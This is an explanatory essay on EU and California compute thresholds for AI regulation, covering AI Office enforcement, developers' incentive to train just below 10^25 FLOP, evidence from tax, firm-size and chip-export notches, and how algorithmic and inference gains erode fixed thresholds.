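The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people. Two days later, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted a Commission official's figures of 145 staff in all, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising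 general-purpose models alone.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The compliance team has roughly one member for each of these companies.

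Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of these providers, writes that providers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The Office must therefore have had a working list of such providers, whether from notifications or its own estimates. The threshold probably helped by letting a small team decide who should get the extra questions without first testing any models.

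As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a successful rebuttal, a designation or a fine. Developers don't have to announce their notifications, so some have probably not been made public. Four months is also a short time. Christoph points out that the Commission's first proceedings under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The record so far shows that the Office can collect information, but it is very little evidence of whether the Office would catch a company that hid a large run.

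A public list of all systemic-risk models would help enforcement. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish one and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but none seems to have appeared. A competitor or a research group could use such a list to spot a model whose estimated compute was well above 10^25 and ask why it was missing. For now, outsiders cannot tell a developer that failed to notify from one whose arguments the Commission accepted.

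Even if a compute threshold perfectly identified the companies that owe a safety assessment, the EU AI Office would still have the harder job of judging whether each assessment is any good, and the threshold doesn't help with that. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office depends partly on companies' own criteria and know-how to define "frontier" and "safe". Developers also choose when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that as a decision.

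### What a round number adds

Almost everything described so far would work with any fixed number, because the two-week deadline, the burden of proof and the fines do not depend on the number being round.

A round threshold could make breaches more likely to be noticed, since that depends partly on people who do not have the statute in front of them. An engineer who sees a total of 1.2 × 10^25 in a training log can tell from the exponent alone that it is over the European threshold. If the threshold were 1.3 × 10^25, the engineer would have to remember the 1.3 as well. The same goes for a journalist or an investor reading a table of estimates. This helps a regulator that relies on tips, though probably only a little, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

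A power of ten is also a convenient name for a class of models, and companies have used it that way when no law required them to. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had told him its new Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. No American reporting duty depended on whether it was a 10^26 model, because President Trump had revoked Biden's order the month before and SB 53 was not yet law, but Anthropic could still expect people to understand the term.

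The statement was hard to check because it didn't include a compute total. At Clark's 2024 prices, $30 million would have paid for about 4.3 × 10^25 operations. That estimate is consistent with what Anthropic said about the American threshold of 10^26, and it would put the model well above the European threshold of 10^25.

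## The incentive to stop just below the line

When a law imposes duties above a compute threshold, a developer planning a run slightly over it has a reason to train a little less. Economists call such a threshold a notch, because crossing it even slightly brings all the duties at once. In the EU, a developer that trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations normally has none of the systemic-risk duties, while one that uses 1.01 × 10^25 has all of them unless the Commission accepts its arguments against applying them. If enough developers train less to avoid the duties, models should bunch just below the threshold and leave a gap just above it.

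### When cutting back pays

Suppose a developer would train its next model with C* operations if no law applied, and the legal threshold is T. Using less compute saves money on chips but produces a worse model. At C* the two effects balance, since otherwise the developer would have picked a different size. A small cut therefore costs almost nothing, and the loss grows faster as the cut gets larger. A simple formula with this shape is:

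Loss from cutting back to T = ½ × k × (ln(C*/T))²

The natural logarithm, ln, makes the loss depend on the proportional size of the cut, and k is a sum of money that sets how quickly the loss grows. If the developer crosses the line instead, it pays a compliance cost, K. Cutting back is the better choice when the loss is smaller than K, which means when:

C*/T < e^√(2K/k)

If k is $200 million and the compliance cost K is $5 million (both invented figures), √(2K/k) is about 0.224 and the limit is about 1.25, so the developer would cut back if its ideal run were up to 25% above the threshold. If compliance cost $20 million instead, the limit would be about 1.56. The table applies both limits to the European threshold.

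| Ideal run (operations) | Loss from cutting back to 10^25 | Choice if K is $5 million | Choice if K is $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | $0.9 million | Cut back | Cut back |
| 1.25 × 10^25 | just under $5 million | Cut back, barely | Cut back |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | $16 million | Cross | Cut back |
| 2 × 10^25 | $48 million | Cross | Cross |
| 4 × 10^25 | $192 million | Cross | Cross |

These ranges are small by the standards of AI. A factor of 1.25 is within the EU's 30% tolerance for compute estimates, so an honest error could put a model across the line as easily as a deliberate cut. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates growth of about 4.6-fold a year in the compute of the largest training runs. At that pace, compute grows by a factor of 1.25 in less than two months and by a factor of 1.56 in about three and a half months.

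Growth also limits how long a notch can hold a developer back. Suppose a company wants to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations for a training run but cuts it to 10^25. If the compute it wants grows 4.6-fold a year, six months later it will want about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, enough that it would cross the line under either assumption about K. A company with a steady budget could stay under the line for years. On this model, bunching should come mainly from mid-sized developers, because the leading ones pass through the range too quickly.

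Cutting training compute to just below the threshold does little for safety, because the model is almost as capable but no longer gets automatic scrutiny from regulators. Developers can also make a model more capable without adding to the compute the law counts, as Erben and colleagues point out, so a model below the threshold may match some of those above it.

### What would strengthen the incentive

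K can include much more than salaries and legal fees, and a delayed release could easily add more to it than the paperwork does. If crossing the line also delayed a release by a month, and a month of sales was worth $50 million, K would rise from $5 million to $55 million. A developer planning a training run of up to 2.1 times the threshold would then cut back to stay below it.

A lower k has a similar effect. With k at $50 million and K at $5 million, the limit is again 1.56. A small company that earns little from each improvement in its model may well have a low k, but it must run much the same safety tests as a large one. The incentive to stop short is therefore probably strongest for newcomers, unless the law lightens their duties.

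For a company that has crossed before, K is only the cost of crossing again, which may be small. Gourio and Roys (2014) make this distinction in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, which models a French rule for firms with 50 or more employees. A firm in the model pays an unrecoverable cost the first time it reaches 50 employees and a payroll tax for every period it stays above the threshold. An AI company that has already hired a safety team and written its procedures has paid most of the one-time cost. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one frontier model, so keeping the next model under 10^26 saves it less than keeping the first one under would have.

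The Commission can also designate models below the line, which weakens the incentive to stop there. If a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the Commission will designate its model anyway, stopping below the line saves it an average of $14 million instead of $20 million, and the limit falls from 1.56 to 1.45.

### Income tax in Pakistan

Economists can measure responses to notches most precisely in tax records, which contain millions of cases. Pakistan's income tax applied each bracket's rate to a person's whole income, not just the part above the cutoff. For a self-employed person earning 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income added 12,500 rupees of tax. Someone earning 510,000 rupees could have worked less and taken home more.

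In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) used the government's records to see how people reacted. Waseem's longer version of the work, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, covers about 4 million returns from 2006 to 2009. The researchers estimated how many people would have reported each income without the notch by fitting a smooth curve to the distribution of incomes, leaving out those near a cutoff. They then compared the curve with the actual returns.

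Returns piled up below every cutoff. For the self-employed, the researchers focused on four cutoffs and on people who did not report income in round thousands. The extra returns just below each of these cutoffs were 1.7 to 5.5 times the number the curve predicted for a 500-rupee band. The matching shortage above each cutoff extended over 35,000 to 40,000 rupees.

Many people did not react to the cutoffs. In the range just above a cutoff, where anyone could gain by earning less, the researchers still found 51% to 86% as many self-employed people as they expected from the curve. For wage earners, who have less control over their income, the figure was about 90%. Some people evidently misunderstood the tax, since 15% to 30% of the self-employed in this range had calculated a tax bill that did not match their declared income, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below the cutoffs.

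AI developers are less likely to overlook a threshold, since they have lawyers and make very few decisions of this size. They may still find it hard to adjust, because a company that has reserved chips and prepared its data might lose more by changing its plan than the formula accounts for. The Pakistani results are a good reason to expect some response to a notch, but they don't reliably show how large it would be for AI.

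### French firms with 49 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee and start a profit-sharing plan, among other obligations. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the effect of these rules using tax records from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturing firms. The number of firms fell sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Firms were also more likely to stay just below the line, with 12% remaining at exactly 49 employees for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

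Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Their model predicts that if every firm counted its staff exactly, none would choose to have between 50 and about 58 employees. The gap would end roughly 20% above the largest unregulated size, and that percentage happens to be close to the smaller range in the invented AI example.

Some of these firms may have had more employees than they declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated staff numbers from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate. The spike at 49 disappeared in the recalculated numbers. Around the threshold, the share of firms declaring fewer employees than they had on their payroll rose from about 50% to 70%. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, those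 with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so careless counting is an unlikely explanation.

Under-reporting was easy because the staff number on a tax return did not affect the tax, and inspectors had little reason to check it. But the declared number was often the only public information about a firm's size. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25% to 60% once that number passed 49. In practice, the declared number triggered the duty, although the law referred to the real one.

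Garicano and colleagues had noticed that the jump was less clear in payroll data. They argued that their cost estimate was still sound because it depended mostly on a general shortage of larger firms and much less on the spike. Askenazy and colleagues advise caution about estimates that assume firms obeyed the law. Their payroll evidence also makes it hard to treat the spike as proof that firms stopped growing.

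Compute thresholds have the same weakness, since developers report their own totals. A cluster of declared totals just below 10^25 FLOP would show that the line affected what companies reported, but showing that they had trained smaller models would require independent measurements.

### Chips built to fit an export limit

The closest case to AI training involves Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. As the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis explains, the rule covered a chip only if it reached both of these limits:

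- a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips;
- a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value.

Both limits were close to the specifications of Nvidia's A100. The A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and its 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second gave it a score of 4,992. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing either figure.

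Nvidia reduced the data rate to 400 gigabytes per second in its new A800, according to specifications that Tech Monitor reported. It later made the H800 by cutting the data rate of its newer H100 by about half, according to a Reuters source cited in Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that peak processing performance did not change. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

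The redesign was worth a lot of money to Nvidia. Fortune (2023) reported that the 2022 restrictions had put $400 million of the company's expected quarterly sales at risk. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of the modified chips to China, and they performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work. In the formula, K was most of a very large market, and k was low because customers lost little from the slower data rate.

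Any chip-to-chip transfer rate below 600 GB/s would have satisfied the rule, but Nvidia set the A800's at 400 GB/s. Companies responding to a threshold do not always stop just below it, which makes their responses harder to spot in data. Nvidia's motive was clear only because it already sold an almost identical chip above the limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took about a year to respond. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the rule's data-rate test that October, so a chip with the A100's processing score needed a licence whatever its data rate. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the bureau believed the modified chips could train AI models nearly as well as the originals.

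The bureau also added a test of performance density, which divides the processing score by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to CSET, an exporter needed a regular licence for a data-centre chip with a score of 4,800, or with a score of 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Some weaker chips fell into a middle band, where sales to China required only an expedited licence. Stars and Stripes (2023) described this as a duty to notify the government before selling chips below the main threshold. Because of the middle band, a company whose chip falls just below the main limit still has some duties, so it gains less by redesigning the chip to get under that limit.

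According to a Bureau of Industry and Security summary, the density test was meant to prevent future workarounds. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) read the change as a warning to chip designers against developing high-performance chips for China, because the rules would eventually cover those chips too. Such a warning can weaken the incentive to stay just below any notch. A company that expects regulators to close the gap within a year has only a year of sales to recover the cost of designing its product to fall below the threshold.

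The chip case shows that a sophisticated company will design a product around a number in a regulation when enough money depends on it. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do to avoid a few million dollars of testing and paperwork. The export rule closed off a market, whereas the AI Act and SB 53 let a developer release its model after meeting certain duties. Nvidia could also spread the cost of a redesign over hundreds of thousands of chips, while a developer that cuts back a training run ends up with a worse model.

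### Looking for a cluster of AI models

To repeat the Pakistani study for AI, researchers would need many accurately measured models close to a threshold. Epoch AI maintains a large public dataset of notable models, but few of them are usable for such a test. Of 70 notable base models from 2023, only 44 had a value for training compute, and those 44 ranged from small models to the largest. Historically, a median of three notable models a year have used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

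Even fewer models were near the American threshold. Grok 3 was the first in the dataset with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that around 30 models would be above that threshold by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

That projection draws future models from the historical spread of training compute, adjusted for how many developers compete near the frontier. It does not include any reaction by developers to laws. A researcher could therefore use it as a rough estimate of what would happen without a notch, like the smooth curve in the Pakistani study. But the difference between 10 and 80 models is far larger than any effect a notch is likely to have.

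Even if developers do stop just below the line, the data might show little sign of it. Suppose 40 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. About two would fall between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25, and about two more between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. If K were $5 million and every developer followed the formula, the two above the line would move below it, leaving four just below and none just above. Without any law, four models near the line would all fall below it by chance one time in sixteen. If developers responded only as often as the self-employed in Pakistan, fewer than one of the 40 models would move.

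Estimation error would hide much of even a complete response. When Garicano and colleagues add random error to their model of French firms, the bulge below 50 employees is visible if the typical error is a factor of about 1.16, but almost impossible to see if it is about 1.65. Outside estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of two, so a model that used 9.5 × 10^24 operations might appear in a dataset at anything from about 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25.

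The gaps in the dataset may not be random either. A developer whose model is close to a threshold has a particular reason not to publish its compute. Epoch AI also includes only models it considers notable, so it leaves out many that are further from the frontier. It knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 operations, but counted only 156 as notable. As 10^25 falls further behind the frontier, the dataset will probably miss more of the mid-sized models whose developers have the strongest reason to stop just below it.

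The training compute estimates for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 are all too far from the European threshold to suggest that their developers were aiming at it.

Even an accurate total of 9 × 10^24 would not show why the developer stopped there. At Clark's 2024 prices, a company with $6 million to spend on chips could afford about 8.7 × 10^24 operations, so it would end up just below the European threshold even if the AI Act did not exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed below 10^26 when no American reporting duty gave Anthropic a reason to keep it there, which is a reason not to assume a legal motive in other cases. A plan for a larger run that a company cut back after learning about the threshold would be better evidence. The EU AI Office can request documents from developers, so it is better placed than outside researchers to find such a plan.

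The public data available in May 2025 could not show convincingly whether developers were bunching their models just below 10^25 FLOP or ignoring the line when they planned them. More models have been trained since then, but a larger sample will help only if the compute estimates also become more accurate.

### Separating the notch from the round number

A threshold of 1.3 × 10^25 would give developers the same kind of reason to stop short as 10^25 does. The formula depends on the ratio between the ideal run and the threshold, not on whether the threshold is round. Nvidia's case fits this, because the company was responding to the consequences of crossing the limits on data rate and processing score. Those limits, 600 and 4,800, were no rounder than many alternatives.

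Cases can cluster at round numbers even without a legal threshold, and a careless researcher could mistake this for an effect of the law. About 60% of self-employed taxpayers in Pakistan reported their income in even thousands. Because the tax cutoffs were also round numbers, some returns would have piled up there without any tax notch. Waseem explains that the researchers corrected for this by looking at the pile-ups at equally round incomes where the tax rate did not change.

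A 2008 reform let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and a new one, which in effect removed the notches. Kleven and Waseem found that the bunching and the gaps at the old cutoffs then disappeared. Those cutoffs were still round numbers, so the jump in tax must have caused the pattern.

Rounding is probably less of a problem for training compute, because developers choose the number of parameters and the amount of data, and the number of operations follows from those choices. For example, a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, both round numbers, uses about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is not round. Outsiders may still round their estimates to the nearest power of ten, which could create a false cluster at the legal thresholds.

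A round threshold might also change how strongly developers respond to a notch. More people are likely to know about a number that is easy to remember, and the Pakistani evidence suggests that misunderstanding kept some taxpayers from reacting. The effect is probably small among companies that can pay lawyers to read the law. A round threshold could even lead some developers to train above it, if they think a model in the 10^26 class will impress customers or investors.

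A good test would compare 10^25 with 10^24, which is just as round but triggers no comparable duties in Europe or California. A cluster of models just below 10^25, with no similar cluster below 10^24, would suggest that the law caused it. Comparing models from before and after August 2025, when the European duties began, would help less, because developers had known the number since December 2023 and could have planned for it. If the Commission ever moves the threshold, researchers will have a test closer to Pakistan's 2008 reform, since any cluster the duties caused below 10^25 should then disappear.

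## How algorithmic efficiency lowers the compute a capability needs

A developer that keeps every model below 10^25 operations can still release a better one each year, because researchers keep finding better model designs, cleaner data and more effective training methods. Any given capability therefore needs less and less training compute, and a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models that have that capability.

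### The erosion formula

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year. If the capability took T operations at the start, then after t years it takes:

T / g^t

Negotiators in Brussels settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The table shows how much compute it would take in December 2026 to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, at three possible rates of algorithmic progress. The prices use Clark's 2024 assumptions, under which the original run cost about $6.9 million.

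| Yearly improvement, g | Compute needed after three years | H100 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 | about 129,000 | about $257,000 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 ÷ 1,000 = 10^22 | about 3,500 | about $7,000 |
| 60-fold | 10^25 ÷ 216,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10^19 | about 16 | about $32 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, threefold a year, efficiency improves by 10% in about a month. If a legislature refuses to raise its threshold by 10%, then about a month later developers can build below the existing threshold what the increase would have allowed. A round number can therefore remain a focal point while the unsupervised models below it become more capable.

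The $32 figure is unrealistic because the formula assumes that g stays constant for three years and is the same for small training runs as for large ones. Developers often use about 20 training tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb for getting the most from a compute budget. On that rule, 4.6 × 10^19 operations would train a model with about 620 million parameters on about 12 billion tokens, only slightly more text than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. There is no sign that a model this small could match GPT-4's full range of abilities.

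### How researchers estimate the rate

Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known early estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They recorded how well language models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted standard test texts, then fitted an equation that separated the effect of more compute and data from the effect of a later publication date. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds this to threefold and gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 and would take about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

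The models in Ho's data predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and predicting text is only part of what people now want from a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Ho, put models on a common scale of capability and combined their scores with their training compute and release dates. The calculation amounts to:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

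Here k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in ln(compute), and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The central estimates were 0.168 for k and, among the most capable models, a rise in b of 0.297 a year. At constant capability, that rise in b lowers ln(compute) by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

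This answer is very sensitive to k. If k were 0.1, the same rise in b would mean that the compute needed falls 19-fold a year, and if k were 0.3, only 2.7-fold. Across the three model families the researchers used, the estimates ranged from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The result also depends on which models the researchers follow. The sixfold figure comes from the models that led in capability. When the researchers instead followed the models with the best methods for their date, which need not be the largest, the central estimate rose to about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The highest is a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, also at MIRI, of how fast later models catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached.

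Catching up to the best models is easier than surpassing them. A developer trying to match last year's best model knows it can be done, can read about some of the methods that worked, and can train on text the stronger model generated. The developer can also focus on the skills that benchmarks measure, so a small model may match an older, larger one on a set of tests yet have much less knowledge of everything else. The leading developer has fewer of these shortcuts, so others can catch up very quickly even if frontier methods improve much more slowly.

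### Gains that depend on scale

Many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), where they tried to reproduce the roughly 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for a decade. Together, the innovations they tested let a modern model trained with 10^15 operations match an LSTM, an older type of neural network, trained with only about 7.9 times as many. For runs of about 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress might bring a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips.

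They also found that progress was uneven. At 2023 levels of compute, the change from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, made up 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of data. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and worked out the new balance in 2022, so both gains came before the EU chose its threshold. An average that includes them is a poor guide to progress over the next three years.

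In a more recent experiment, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model recipes with public collections of training text, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on these combinations with up to 10^19 operations and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year.

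Patel and Han doubt that the balance between data and recipes holds for large models. Small models have little capacity, and poor text harms them more, while many advances in model design matter because they keep very large training runs from breaking down.

This makes it hard to quote a single rate even for one company. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, efficiency has improved about 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the 2026 methods in a run of 10^25 operations, and the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the improvement is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress the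 first way, and that this explains the rumours of tenfold yearly gains.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, runs of up to 10^19 operations | about 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Capability on a common scale | about 6-fold | 15 months |
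| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best methods | Capability on a common scale | about 9-fold | 13 months |
| Scher | Catching up with an existing capability | up to 60-fold | 7 months |

For the European threshold, a threefold to tenfold efficiency gain each year seems a reasonable working range. At those rates, matching a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations would take between 10^22 and 3.7 × 10^23 operations in 2026. The lower figure is less certain, because the newest methods help less at smaller scales.

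### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, a year after the agreement in Brussels. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek also reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, which Nvidia had modified to fit American export rules. If both figures are right, each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is 17% of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic or 35% in 16-bit. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit, so the share was probably nearer 17%, slightly below the range that Erben and colleagues call typical. To reach 10^25 FLOP in the same number of hours, the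 chips would have had to sustain about 53% of their 8-bit peak, which would be unusually high. V3 was therefore very probably below the threshold, if DeepSeek's chip-hours are right.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks and came close to the leading closed models of the time. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B only five months earlier and had used more than eleven times as much compute to train it. This gap reflects both progress over time and differences between developers, who vary widely in efficiency at any one date. Meta, for example, had deliberately chosen a dense design, although mixture-of-experts models already existed. Treating the whole gap as five months of progress would give an implausible yearly improvement of about 350-fold.

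GPT-4 is a better starting point. If the usual estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for its training is right, DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth as much compute 21 months later, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. Because V3 was also the better model, the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell faster than that.

The European Commission did not lower its threshold to cover models like V3 when it issued its guidelines in July 2025. V3 can enter the systemic-risk category only if the Commission designates it, and the Commission has not announced a designation. Leaving V3 out is defensible if the threshold exists to single out the most advanced models, because V3 was still slightly behind them. But V3 was more capable than the original GPT-4, the model the Commission named when it explained the number. The threshold had therefore stopped covering every model at least as capable as GPT-4 within a year of the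 agreement and before any of the Act's duties applied.

### A faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that its base models had begun improving much faster. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as a measure that developers could use for shared safety standards. Log-perplexity is another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

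In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The data covered 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which had been kept out of their training. Two straight lines fit the data best with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of this measure, fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

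These rates cannot go into the erosion formula, because g measures how much less compute a fixed result takes and OpenAI did not publish the compute. Raschka notes this gap and says he would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP. Loss would also fall faster if OpenAI had begun to train much larger models. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks something like this should be the default explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Better methods would still explain some of the improvement, but the sudden break would come from the delay.

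The measurements may also be misleading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledged that the code sample was small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from about 4 to 10 times, depending on how the researchers fit the trend. It adds that two broad capability indices show no break at the same date. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, an ability that raises their scores on the indices but that pretraining loss does not measure.

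The acceleration is a good reason to think older estimates of g may be too low for 2026. OpenAI would have to publish each model's training compute and the results of training its older methods at several sizes before anyone could use the acceleration to calculate a new estimate.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of a model's ability can also come from training after pre-training, judging by OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two models from that period with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models such as o3. Reasoning models also drove the faster progress that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities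 Accelerated?* (2026) found on three of the four capability measures it examined.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same objection to a loss-based limit on AI development. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that a limit on pretraining would push developers to get more from reinforcement learning.

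A compute threshold handles this better than a limit on loss would, because both the EU and California count reinforcement learning towards a model's total. But they count every operation equally, even though some add more capability than others. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the base version of V3. The training after pre-training took roughly 8 × 10^23 operations, about a fifth of R1's total and 8% of the European threshold. It turned a good conventional model into one that competed with OpenAI's first reasoning model. An official who saw only the totals before and after, 3.3 × 10^24 and about 4.1 × 10^24, would have had no reason to expect such a change.

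### Compute spent on answers

Developers and users can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and none of this compute counts towards the threshold. Repeated attempts are the simplest case. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem 5% of the time and a program can check each answer. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

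1 − 0.95^n

With 20 attempts the chance is 64%, and with 100 it is more than 99%. A model needs about two operations per active parameter per token, so a model like V3 would use about 7.4 × 10^16 operations to write 100 answers of 10,000 tokens each. At Clark's rate of useful work, one H100 could do that in about a minute and a half, though chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text.

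*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a larger hypothetical case, in which a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model can try repeatedly or reason for longer. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could produce a frontier model below a threshold. Three of their four methods fine-tune, reuse or expand existing models or components. The fourth uses more compute to generate answers than would normally be efficient, and needs no extra training.

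This substitution has limits. Repeated attempts help most when correct answers are easy to identify, as with code or a mathematical proof, and much less when the only test is a slow laboratory experiment. Barnett notes that a dangerous task that needs an enormous amount of computation for each answer may be feasible only on large clusters, which governments may already be monitoring.

Developers can also reach a given capability with a smaller model trained on more data, which takes more training compute but is cheaper to run for millions of customers. Patel and Han write that some frontier models learn from up to 100 times as much data as would make the best use of their training compute. Commercial models therefore tend to be trained with more compute than their capabilities strictly require. A small group that wanted a powerful model for its own use would have less reason to train this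 way, and could reach the same capability with less training compute by building a larger model and paying more for each answer.

### Whether fixed thresholds must fail

Hooker cites changes like these as evidence that fixed compute thresholds will fail to reduce risk. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that legislators who set such thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released about seven months earlier with more than twenty times as many parameters.

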